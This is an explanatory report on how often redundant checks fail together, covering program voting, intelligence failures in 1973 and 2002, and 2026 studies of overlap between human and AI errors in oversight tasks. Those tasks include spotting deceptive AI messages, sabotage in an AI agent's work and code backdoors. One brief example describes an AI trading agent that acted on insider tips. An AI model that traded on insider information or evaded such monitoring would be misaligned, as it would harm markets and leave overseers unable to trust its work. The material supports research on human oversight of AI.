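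| Programs in the group | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting achieved less than half of the possible gain, and only about a quarter when all the programs came from one model. Using different models helped most, and all twelve models did better when grouped with other models than with copies of themselves. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Asking a model to be unconventional changed its code slightly but had almost no effect on its failures.

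In absolute terms, average reliability rose only slightly, from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The 0.88 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own counts, in which about 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests also passed every other test. The way the averages weight different problems may explain the gap.

The best single model also beat every combination. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash benefited most from voting, with an effectiveness of 0.69 for five programs. Groups of five drawn from the weak models Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B did worse under voting than their average member.

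The effectiveness figures depend on the choice of tests. The calculation treats every test of a problem as equally hard, so if voting gains less because some inputs are hard for all the agents, that loss counts against voting. This is the right method for someone deciding whether a vote is worth paying for. But two-thirds of the tests were edge cases, which a program in ordinary use would meet far less often, so the 0.43 would not necessarily hold for other uses.

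Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems to find out why they failed. On one problem, which asks whether values on a grid are connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same fault: they relied on totals such as the size of the grid instead of the arrangement of the values. Programs that fail in different patterns can therefore share a mistake. Brilliant and colleagues had found the reverse in the student programs, where unrelated errors led to shared failures.

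The study left out the largest models because of cost, and some of the models it included, such as Claude 3 Haiku, were already old. The stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, but programs from the same strong model still failed alike. Contest problems are also short and precisely specified. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this favours independence, since models could misread a vague specification in the same way.

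### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

A project that buys programs from three AI companies, in three languages, nominally has forced diversity. By Littlewood and Miller's formula, this lowers the rate of joint failure only if it changes which cases are hard. The formula for the wrong circle is as easy to write in Rust as in Pascal, so changing the language did not remove that fault. Language matters more for faults that depend on it, such as running out of memory or overflowing an integer, which may be why mixing languages helped a little on the contest problems.

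Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists what two AI systems can have in common: training data, the model they descend from, the training procedure, the surrounding tools, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Switching to a different vendor changes the training procedure and part of the ancestry, but the training data usually still overlap because companies draw on the same public code. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, likewise warn that models may not behave independently even if they differ in provider, architecture and size.

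Some changes of supplier made a large difference, but nobody could have predicted which ones from the companies' names. Moving to Codex removed the circle fault, while moving among the other four harnesses often did not.

Ghanem therefore argues that independence is a property of a pair of systems on a given set of cases and has to be measured. When one system builds software and another checks it, he proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted separately. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the checker misses 30% of the builder's errors and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the two share blind spots.

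In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), AI agents wrote tests for three small services containing 46 planted faults. An agent that started without the builder's conversation caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. Using an agent from another company brought no further improvement, though with only 46 faults the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. The builders' own programs were correct, so the experiment tested how well each agent finds faults in general. It did not test whether an agent from another company would notice the mistakes that the builder itself tends to make.

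## How far results about programs apply to analysts

A government whose analysts work separately from its AI system gets two answers to the same question, much as it would from two versions of a program. The table matches each part of the 1986 experiment with its counterpart in crisis analysis.

| In the 1986 experiment | In crisis analysis | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| One written specification | One tasking question for both channels | Largely, since both inherit its flaws |
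| Textbooks open to every student | Intelligence reports that both channels read | Yes, and the reports matter more |
| A gold program with the correct answers | Events, which may settle the question late or never | No |
| A million random cases | A few crises, some of them disguised by an adversary | No |
| A voting program | A decision-maker | Partly, since a person can ask for reasons |

A tasking question is much looser than a program specification. The launch problem defined 241 outputs, whereas a question such as "Is Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme?" leaves "rebuilding" undefined. Two channels may disagree only because they interpreted the question differently, or they may both accept an assumption built into it.

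Knight and Leveson let their students consult the same books, but an intelligence report differs from a textbook because it is part of the input. The simulated radar data in their experiment were correct by definition, so a version could fail only by mishandling them. Analysts who believe a false report can all reason well and still be wrong. The software experiments did not test errors of this kind, so they may understate how often analysts fail together.

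Crisis analysis also has no gold program to check answers against. If a government mobilises after a warning and no attack follows, it may never learn whether the warning was false or the mobilisation deterred the attack. No one can test the channels on a million crises either. Littlewood and colleagues explain that test results predict a program's reliability only if the test cases represent the cases it will handle in use, and a handful of past crises are unlikely to represent the next one.

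### Where analysts differ from programs

The software results are a weaker guide to analysts partly because a program normally returns an answer with no sign of doubt, while an analyst can give a probability. Suppose one team puts the chance of an attack at 5% and another at 30%. A vote would record that both think an attack unlikely, but a 30% chance may be enough to justify calling up reserves.

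Unlike finished programs, analysts can also explain their reasoning, ask what a question means and revise their view when somebody finds a flaw in it. A decision-maker who compares the reasons behind two answers may find an error that comparing only the answers would miss.

The most promising difference is between people and AI models. An analyst and a language model are less alike than two students trained in similar courses, so they may find different cases hard and make fewer joint errors. But models learn from text that people wrote and may pick up the same misconceptions, so the overlap in errors has to be measured.

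Other differences make the problem worse for analysts. They have higher error rates, so voting helps them less. They also depend on the same reporting, and an adversary may choose the cases. In the earlier example of 100 questions, if an adversary always picked one of the ten hard ones, the joint error rate for two channels with the same blind spots would rise from 3.6% to 36%.

Official inquiries into two intelligence failures show how this happens. They are poor evidence of how often it happens, because governments rarely appoint commissions to investigate attacks that analysts predicted.

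### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973. Israel's military intelligence branch had rated the probability of war "low" and even "lower than low" until early that morning, when its director warned of an attack at 6 p.m. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry, blamed the branch's rigid attachment to what insiders called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

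The branch had received numerous warnings and could see forces of unprecedented size along both fronts. Its analysts interpreted the Syrian forces as a defensive deployment and the Egyptian forces as an exercise like those of earlier years. Egypt was using the exercise as cover for the attack.

Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, describes other measures that gave the same impression. Egypt and Syria welcomed American peace initiatives and planted a newspaper story about neglected Soviet equipment near the Suez Canal. Syria dug in its tanks as if to resist an attack. Shlaim draws on Barton Whaley's study of Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union, which attributes Stalin's surprise to Germany's success in making the warnings less ambiguous. Such deception is a shared cause of error, because it makes the same wrong answer look right to everyone who sees the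 evidence.

Israel did not have several national channels that failed together. The Agranat Commission found that military intelligence was the only body doing intelligence research, and that its assessment was the only one that reached ministers. Some people outside it did better. The director of naval intelligence issued a war warning to the fleet because Egyptian ships were moving in unusual patterns, according to Oren (2022), in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?*. He had less access to secret reporting than the national analysts, but he was working from different evidence. Zvi Zamir, head of the foreign intelligence service Mossad, also gave the government a correct warning that it did not heed, according to Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*

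The American and Israeli assessments are the better example of two channels failing together. CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* reports that the agency's analysts also concluded that the Arabs, being militarily weaker, would not attack. The analysts did not consider that leaders might risk losing a war for political gain. This is close to the Israeli error, since both services assumed that Egypt would fight only if it expected to do well militarily. However, the two assessments were not fully separate, because the Americans relied heavily on the Israeli one.

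An intern at the US National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, also dissented. Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* recounts that she concluded in September that war was imminent. Her colleagues gradually came to agree, but the rules barred the agency from issuing finished assessments. She briefed the CIA on 4 October and met scepticism.

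The Agranat Commission wanted more than one national assessment. According to Shlaim, its proposals included an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, an independent research department in the Foreign Ministry and an evaluation unit in Mossad. It also wanted military intelligence to pass on conflicting views from its own researchers. An Israeli commission had recommended something similar in 1963, and Roll reports that most of the Agranat proposals did not become permanent either. Military intelligence resisted losing its leading role, and politicians had little interest in a quarrel over it.

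Israel did become somewhat more pluralist, and by 2023 military intelligence shared responsibility for assessing Gaza with the domestic security service, Shin Bet. Neither agency foresaw the Hamas attack of 7 October. Roll describes a belief across the agencies, which came in considerable part from political leaders, that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas wanted quiet. Having a second agency did not help because it held the same belief. The case is an imperfect test of plural assessment, though, because military intelligence remained dominant.

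Oren, in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (2022), doubts that extra assessments would have helped in 1973. He thinks the inquiry was too lenient on the politicians. In his account, they thought acting on the warning signs three weeks before an election would be worse than waiting, and they trusted the army to repel an invasion easily. Prime Minister Golda Meir had also heard directly from King Hussein of Jordan, on 25 September, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. But she ordered full mobilisation on 6 October, once her intelligence chief expected war that day. This suggests that the assessment mattered, and that an earlier warning could have changed her decision if she had believed it.

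### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and had biological and chemical weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq had no stockpiles. The main inquiry into the error was the WMD Commission, chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, which published its *Report to the President of the United States* in 2005.

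A joint estimate is the closest thing in intelligence to a vote among versions. Each agency can agree or dissent, and one senior official complained to the panel that the FBI's vote counted as much as the Department of Energy's, whatever the subject. The nuclear judgement depended largely on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, while the Department of Energy thought they were for small rockets.

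| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes, mainly because of the tubes |
| National Security Agency and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Probably not | Yes, because of other evidence |
| State Department intelligence bureau | Probably not | Evidence inadequate |

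The majority was wrong on both questions. On the tubes, it overruled the Department of Energy, which had the most nuclear expertise. On the programme as a whole, Energy voted with the majority but rejected the majority's main evidence, the tubes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached the conclusion without the tubes, and the WMD Commission found the other evidence too weak to support it. Comparing the agencies' reasons would have revealed the conflict, but the estimate's wording, "most agencies believe", obscured it. An Energy analyst told the commission that nobody had put political pressure on the department, but that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the claim.

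The common cause of the errors was the assumption that Iraq still had weapons programmes and was hiding them. The agencies had some reason to assume this, because they had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work, and they were determined not to do so again. They came to treat evidence against the assumption as Iraqi deception. CIA analysts, for example, described the rocket explanation as a likely cover story. In 2002 this expectation of deception kept analysts from correcting a false belief, whereas in 1973 a real deception had misled the analysts.

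Agencies also became more confident when others agreed with them. Army experts on conventional weapons judged the tubes unsuitable for rockets, which made the CIA surer of its own view. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those Iraq had used in its 81-millimetre rockets in 1996. Energy had published the details in August 2001, but the Army's two main rocket analysts had not looked them up and did not know them, so the Army's opinion was less useful as a separate check than it seemed. In September 2002 the CIA declined an officer's suggestion to obtain the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, because the agency had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

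Shared reporting did similar damage to the biological estimate, which relied almost entirely on one Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball. A foreign service questioned him and denied the Americans direct access. Between January 2000 and September 2001, US military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from him about mobile laboratories that did not exist. The WMD Commission found that analysts often could not tell whether a series of CIA reports came from several sources or only one. Allied services made this worse by exchanging information without naming their sources, so one informant's reports could look like independent confirmation from several governments.

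One judgement could then support another. A senior chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's biological reporting changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. The United States more than doubled its satellite imaging of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and analysts who did not know this mistook the increase in images for an increase in activity.

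The State Department's bureau was the only agency to reject the nuclear conclusion. The Carnegie Endowment quotes its dissent, which called the available evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment". According to the Arms Control Association, the bureau's head, Carl Ford, also told administration officials that Iraq might not have restarted its programme. Oren lists the bureau among the agencies that were wrong about Iraq's weapons, which is unfair on the nuclear question. He adds that the same agencies were right about Iran four years later.

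The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, also concluded that the tubes were for rockets. When it received documents that supposedly recorded a sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. One of the mistakes in them was a date given as Wednesday 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. The documents had reached the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, but the CIA was slow to examine them.

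The WMD Commission criticised weapons analysts for never seriously asking whether Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons and was bluffing. But it doubted that consulting specialists on Iraqi politics would have changed the estimate, because they too assumed that he would not destroy his stocks. Experts from different fields are unlikely to correct an assumption they share. The Department of Energy and the international inspectors did better on the aluminium tubes because they tested the claim against technical facts.

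### When people know there is a backup

A program runs the same way whether or not others run beside it, but people may behave differently once they know that somebody else is checking. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argues that adding people as a safeguard can therefore make a system less safe. He was writing about calls after the attacks of 11 September 2001 for more guards at American nuclear sites, and he identifies three ways in which adding people can backfire.

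One is common-mode error, in which a safeguard introduces a cause of failure that defeats the whole system. Suppose one guard in 1,000 would secretly help attackers. A force of 20 then has a 2% chance of including such a guard, and a force of 100 has almost a 10% chance. A traitor is worse than a faulty version in a vote, because one traitor with keys and a weapon may be enough to defeat the system. For analysts, the nearest equivalent is that each extra team with access to secret reporting gives an adversary more people to recruit and more places from which plans can leak.

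Analysts can also shirk, each making less effort because others share the responsibility. This can cancel much of the benefit of a second channel even if the two never fail for the same reason. Suppose an AI-assisted team and a human team would each be wrong on 10% of questions, independently, so that both are wrong on 1%. If each team checks its work less carefully because the other exists, and each error rate rises to 15%, still independently, both will be wrong on 2.25%.

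The last is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they believe a backup will protect them. Knight and Leveson mention a suggestion that N-version programming would make elaborate development procedures unnecessary, and that developers could buy versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. According to the Agranat Commission, Israel's army similarly trusted its intelligence branch to give enough warning to call up the reserves, so it never prepared a detailed plan for holding off a surprise attack on both fronts with regular forces alone. A president who knows that a separate human team has endorsed the AI's analysis might likewise act faster or on weaker evidence.

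The evidence for these effects is modest. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one on common-mode error. The simulation started from Sagan's assumptions, so it shows that his argument is coherent but not that real organisations behave this way.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes further ways in which extra guards could do harm, such as by weakening guards' sense of being valued members of a team. He cites interviews and other information suggesting that such effects had appeared at some American nuclear plants after 2001. But he also points out, as Sagan accepts, that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding more would bring no substantial benefit.

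The same reply applies to a separate team of analysts. Such a team would do more harm than good only if it made the AI-assisted analysts considerably more careless or the decision-maker considerably bolder. Nobody appears to have measured either effect in an intelligence agency. A trial that counted only the errors the human team caught would miss both effects, because they would appear in the AI-assisted analysts' work and in the decisions that followed.

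## Measured overlap between human and AI errors

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models the same 3,957 questions in the summer of 2026 and recorded who got each one wrong. Three smaller studies from the same year also bear on shared errors in matters of judgement, and their results range from almost complete overlap to almost none.

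The 3,957 questions come from eight collections of tasks related to supervising AI, such as deciding whether a chatbot's message is deceptive. The 416 participants were online workers recruited through Prolific. Three participants answered each question without AI help, and their most common answer counted as the human committee's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered five times, and again the most common answer counted.

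### How often both were wrong

The committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Their joint results were:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

If the committee's and Sonnet's errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.375 × 0.347, or 13%, of the questions. They were both wrong on 22%. The committee was right on about 37% (12.7 / 34.7) of the questions Sonnet got wrong. Under independence this would be 62.5%, the committee's accuracy on all questions. The committee and Gemini were both wrong on 23% of the questions, and the committee was right on 36% of those Gemini got wrong.

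On the 3,163 questions that Shi and colleagues held out for testing, the error correlation (phi) between committees and models was 0.41. This is close to the 0.42 in the earlier example of 100 questions, but the committees caught a smaller share of errors than the second channel in that example because they were wrong far more often.

Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's (phi = 0.60) than with the committees'. On the held-out questions, Gemini was right on 24% of Sonnet's errors and the committees on 37%, although their overall accuracy was almost equal (64.9% for Gemini and 64.6% for the committees). The committees were right on more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini was in seven of the eight collections. Three online workers were therefore more useful for checking Sonnet than another AI company's model that was about as accurate.

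### Where the overlap comes from

The overlap varied greatly between tasks. The table gives the results for Sonnet on the held-out questions.

| Task | Questions | Committee right | Sonnet right | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge claims about cultures | 1,227 | 71% | 73% | 40% |
| Decide whether a household robot should refuse a task | 511 | 85% | 78% | 46% |
| Guess which of two replies a user preferred | 412 | 46% | 53% | 36% |
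| Spot a deceptive message from an AI | 371 | 47% | 47% | 28% |
| Answer factual questions that need a web search | 240 | 80% | 81% | 53% |
| Solve reasoning puzzles | 238 | 40% | 49% | 22% |
| Spot sabotage in an AI agent's work | 106 | 60% | 69% | 52% |
| Judge when to treat social groups differently | 58 | 38% | 84% | 44% |

If the errors were independent, the last column would match the committee's accuracy. It is lower in every row except the last, which is based on only nine errors by Sonnet.

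People and the model both do worse on the harder collections, so their errors would overlap more than chance predicts even if they were independent within each collection. This explains little of the excess overlap. Both would be wrong on 11.7% of the held-out questions if errors were independent across all of them, and on 13.4% if errors were independent within each collection. Both were wrong on 20.9%. More than four-fifths of the excess therefore arises within collections, where people and the model tended to miss the same questions, as Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function describes.

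Part of the excess may come from faulty answer keys. Shi and colleagues required reference answers to be at least 90% accurate, so some could be wrong. If a committee and a model both answer such a question correctly, they are counted as failing together. Some questions also lacked information that both channels needed. In the task about preferred replies, neither the workers nor the models saw the earlier conversation, which the original user had seen before choosing.

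The deception questions show how overlapping errors can make agreement misleading. Each had a yes-or-no answer, and the committee and Sonnet gave the same answer to 262 of the 371. They were wrong on 143 of those, or 55%, so anyone who took their agreement as confirmation would have been wrong more often than right. Two channels that are each right less than half the time will normally produce this result, and these questions are in the test partly because models do badly on them.

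### Choosing a side

Exactly one of the committee and Sonnet was right on 28.2% of all the questions, and in 45% of these cases (12.7 / 28.2) it was the committee. When exactly one of the committee and Gemini was right, it was the committee in 48% of cases.

A decision-maker who settled these cases by tossing a coin would be right on 63.9% of all questions (49.8% + 14.1%), slightly worse than always following Sonnet. The human channel improves accuracy only if the decision-maker picks the right side more than 55% of the time. Picking it 80% of the time would raise overall accuracy to 72.4%, and always picking it would raise accuracy to 78.0%.

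Shi and colleagues tried to automate the choice between the human and the AI answer. Most of their rules compared how confident each side was, measuring a model's confidence by what it stated or by how consistently it answered. They tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, rescaling method and human–AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination chosen after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source. When all the held-out questions were pooled, the best rule for pairing unaided committees with Sonnet raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%, but a perfect choice between the two answers on every question would have reached 79.1%.

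The rules did poorly because confidence is a weak guide to who is right. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the three workers.

Confidence is also a poor guide to the errors that matter most. On 39 dangerous household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, while all three workers gave the right one. The rule treated the two sides as equally confident and broke the tie in the model's favour.

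Knowing what kind of mistake each side tends to make would have helped more. On household tasks that specified the objects and actions, the committees refused 63 tasks that Sonnet accepted, of which 48 were dangerous and 15 were safe. Siding with the committee in these cases would therefore have been right 76% of the time. The same rule would have been right only 59% of the time against Gemini, so a lesson learned from one model may not carry over to its replacement.

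### What help from the AI does to the overlap

Shi and colleagues also had separate groups of workers answer the questions with AI help, using two methods. In the first, Sonnet proposed up to three answers, each with a short reason, and the worker chose. The workers saw the answers in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, because earlier research had found that people defer to a ranked list. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to the worker, and then drafted a final answer for the worker to review.

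| | Sonnet's errors: unaided | Sonnet's errors: with Sonnet's suggestions | Gemini's errors: unaided | Gemini's errors: with Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Committee right when the AI was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Correction rate | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| Phi | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

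Both methods made the workers more accurate where the AI was right and much less accurate where it was wrong. The correction rate fell by about two-fifths with each method. Gemini's subtasks still raised overall accuracy by two points, so an agency that tracked only its analysts' accuracy would have recorded an improvement and missed the loss of corrections. The maximum accuracy from choosing perfectly between the workers' and the AI's answers fell from 78.0% to 72.4% with Sonnet's suggestions and from 76.6% to 71.4% with Gemini's subtasks.

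Workers who had seen Sonnet's suggestions shared its errors about as much as Gemini did, with a phi of 0.62 for the workers and 0.60 for Gemini. By this measure, seeing the suggestions eliminated the advantage of having a person rather than a second model check Sonnet's answers.

When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, workers who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the preferred replies. The workers had little left to decide in the subtasks, and on the questions about cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of them.

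One question was whether an AI trading agent's report to its manager was deceptive. The agent had bought shares after an insider's tips, and the reference answer is "not deceptive" because the report disclosed the role the tips had played. All three unaided workers got this right. Three other workers saw Sonnet's argument for "deceptive" beside its weaker argument for "not deceptive". All three chose "deceptive", though they were less confident than the unaided workers.

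Both methods of AI help raised the committees' accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on the questions about treating groups differently, where the unaided committees were right only 38% of the time. But Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 points on the factual questions that needed a web search, because Sonnet had to make suggestions without searching.

The workers in this study reviewed the AI's answers, as proposals for human oversight usually ask operators to do, and caught roughly one error in five. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. Showing only the evidence would cost less than using a separate team, but Shi and colleagues did not try it in either of their two methods.

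### How far to trust these figures

The comparison between aided and unaided workers is observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies over the same month, and their records do not show random assignment of workers. Differences between the groups of workers may therefore account for some of the fall in the correction rate. But the fall was large, it appeared with two models and two methods, and the way the workers used the suggestions explains it well.

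The fall in the correction rate is more certain than the rate itself. The participants earned about 15 dollars for an hour-long session and had no particular expertise. Professionals would probably be right more often, which would raise the rate. The researchers also did not know whether workers had looked things up online. If some "unaided" workers consulted a chatbot, the measured overlap would be larger than the overlap among people working entirely alone.

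Shi and colleagues kept only collections of tasks on which a trial model scored below 70%, because they needed enough errors to compare. They dropped a test of finding hidden backdoors in code, for example, because the model already scored about 96%. The results therefore apply to tasks that are difficult for AI, and do not show whether people would catch the rare errors of a model that is nearly always right. A system that a government has come to depend on is more likely to be of the second kind. Sonnet and Gemini Flash were also not their makers' strongest models.

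### Forecasts and the shared outcome

Crisis analysis often involves forecasting probabilities, which can be wrong by degrees. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when a person can safely use an AI's forecasts without knowing how accurate they are. Their model assumes that the person does know how the AI's forecasts relate to their own.

If the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, and the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relationship to the truth, giving the AI a small weight always reduces the person's average squared error. If the errors are positively correlated, a benefit is guaranteed only when:

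γ < δ × n

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sides' errors that the person considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the person's own forecasts that is noise. If a fifth of that variation is noise, γ must be less than a fifth of δ for the guarantee to hold. The better the person's own forecasts are, the less shared error it takes to remove the guarantee.

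The same mathematics also applies with the roles reversed. An agency that knew its AI's record but not its human team's could be sure of gaining from the team only if the errors the AI and the team shared were small compared with the team's minimum skill. This condition becomes stricter as the AI becomes more reliable.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and AI errors in two sets of forecasts. It was 0.22 for people and GPT-5-mini predicting effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments, and 0.96 for expert forecasters and GPT-5 on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a test of predicting real events.

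The researchers also tried to reduce the overlap by instructing the models differently, for example by telling them to predict and offset human mistakes. Only one of twelve combinations of instruction and data made the correlation negative. When GPT-5-mini was told to take a contrarian position on the survey experiments, the correlation moved to −0.34, but the model's own squared error rose by almost a quarter. Combining its forecasts with the human ones reduced the human error by 6%, compared with 3% without special instructions.

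The figure of 0.96 probably does not measure how much human and AI errors overlap. The human forecasters' average squared error on ForecastBench was 0.514, while somebody who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Experts should not do twice as badly, so the data may match forecasts to outcomes incorrectly. That mistake would make people and the model appear wrong on the same questions. It would also explain why telling GPT-5 to be contrarian cut its error by more than half.

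Even without a mistake in the data, this kind of correlation overstates the overlap. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing about them answer 50% to every question, each with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of about ten points. Both forecasts are far too low when an event happens and far too high when it doesn't. The outcomes contribute 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's errors, and the forecaster's own variation adds 0.01, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / 0.26, or 0.96. It is this high because neither forecaster could foresee the events, even though their answers are independent of each other.

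### Three models and one crowd

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet. Each model gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between the errors of any two models was between 0.74 and 0.82, averaging 0.77. After Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the average was 0.78.

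Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single forecaster. By the standard formula, averaging three sources with a correlation of 0.77 reduces error as much as averaging 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3. The paper contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people, but that research may have measured errors differently, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The phi of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini is safer evidence that models resemble one another, because it is based on right and wrong answers.

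Spiro also looked for signs that the models had inherited human biases. For each category of question, such as health, economics or technology, Spiro calculated how far the models and the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance of a "yes". For questions settled before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the models' and the crowd's overestimates had a correlation of 0.87, but with only five categories this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Both were about 25 points too high on technology questions, while on health questions the models overestimated by 12 points and the crowd slightly underestimated. For questions settled after the release, the correlation was −0.28, but Spiro could not distinguish the change from chance.

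If people absorb a model's errors from general exposure, a human channel could lose its independence even if nobody on the team uses AI at work. Spiro tested for this absorption on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes. After allowing for that, the remaining movement towards the models was small and not statistically significant. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found, so it does not rule out absorption. The Metaculus crowd is also unusually skilled, with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model.

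### Journal editors judging research ideas

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports the most independent errors. The study reduced 120 recent management research articles to short pitches and asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to guess which of four prestige tiers each article's journal belonged to. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. About three experts judged each pitch, and their majority verdict was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches without a tie.

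Gong and colleagues trained models on 4,479 earlier pitches and the journal tier of each. Two of these models combined were right on 60.8% of all 120 pitches. On the 89 pitches, either the experts or the combined models, or both, were right on 77.5%, and both were wrong on the other 22.5%.

If the models' 60.8% accuracy also holds for the 89 pitches, independent errors would leave both wrong on 22.9% of them (0.584 × 0.392). The observed figure is almost identical, so phi is about zero. If the models were right on between 50 and 58 of the 89, phi would be between about −0.13 and 0.09. With so few pitches, chance could also hide a modest real correlation, so the result is compatible with a phi of 0.2 but hardly with one of 0.41.

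The correction rate was about 43%, somewhat higher than the online workers' rate. But the experts would have been little help to someone who had to choose between their verdict and the models'. On the same assumption, exactly one side was right on 47 pitches, and the experts were right on only 15 of them. Tossing a coin on those 47 would give an overall accuracy of 51%, ten points lower than following the models. To do better than the models, the person choosing would have to pick the right side on more than two-thirds of the 47.

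The experts' confidence did not predict whether they were right, so it would not have helped in deciding when to rely on them. The trained models' confidence did predict accuracy: across the eight social sciences that Gong and colleagues tested, the 10% of answers in which a model was most confident were right 95% of the time on average. This suggests that a workable rule for that task is to follow the model when it is very confident and consult people otherwise. General-purpose models' confidence was not reliable in this way. GPT-5.5 was right on about 32% of the pitches across the eight fields and was severely overconfident.

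### Why the studies disagree

| Study | People | AI | Cases | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Online workers | Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | 3,163 questions | 0.41 |
| Byun and Wilder | Expert forecasters | GPT-5 | 181 events | 0.96, doubtful |
| Byun and Wilder | Forecasters of experiments | GPT-5-mini | 43 experiments | 0.22 |
| Gong and colleagues | Journal editors | Two specially trained models | 89 pitches | About 0 |

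The forecasting figures include the shared outcome, so they are not on the same scale as the other two. The difference between 0.41 and zero still needs an explanation.

One likely cause of the difference is how much the difficulty varied. Shi and colleagues' questions ranged from easy to nearly impossible, and people and models tended to find the same ones hard. The pitches may nearly all have been hard, since a single expert was right only 36% of the time. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, such uniform difficulty would leave the errors nearly independent.

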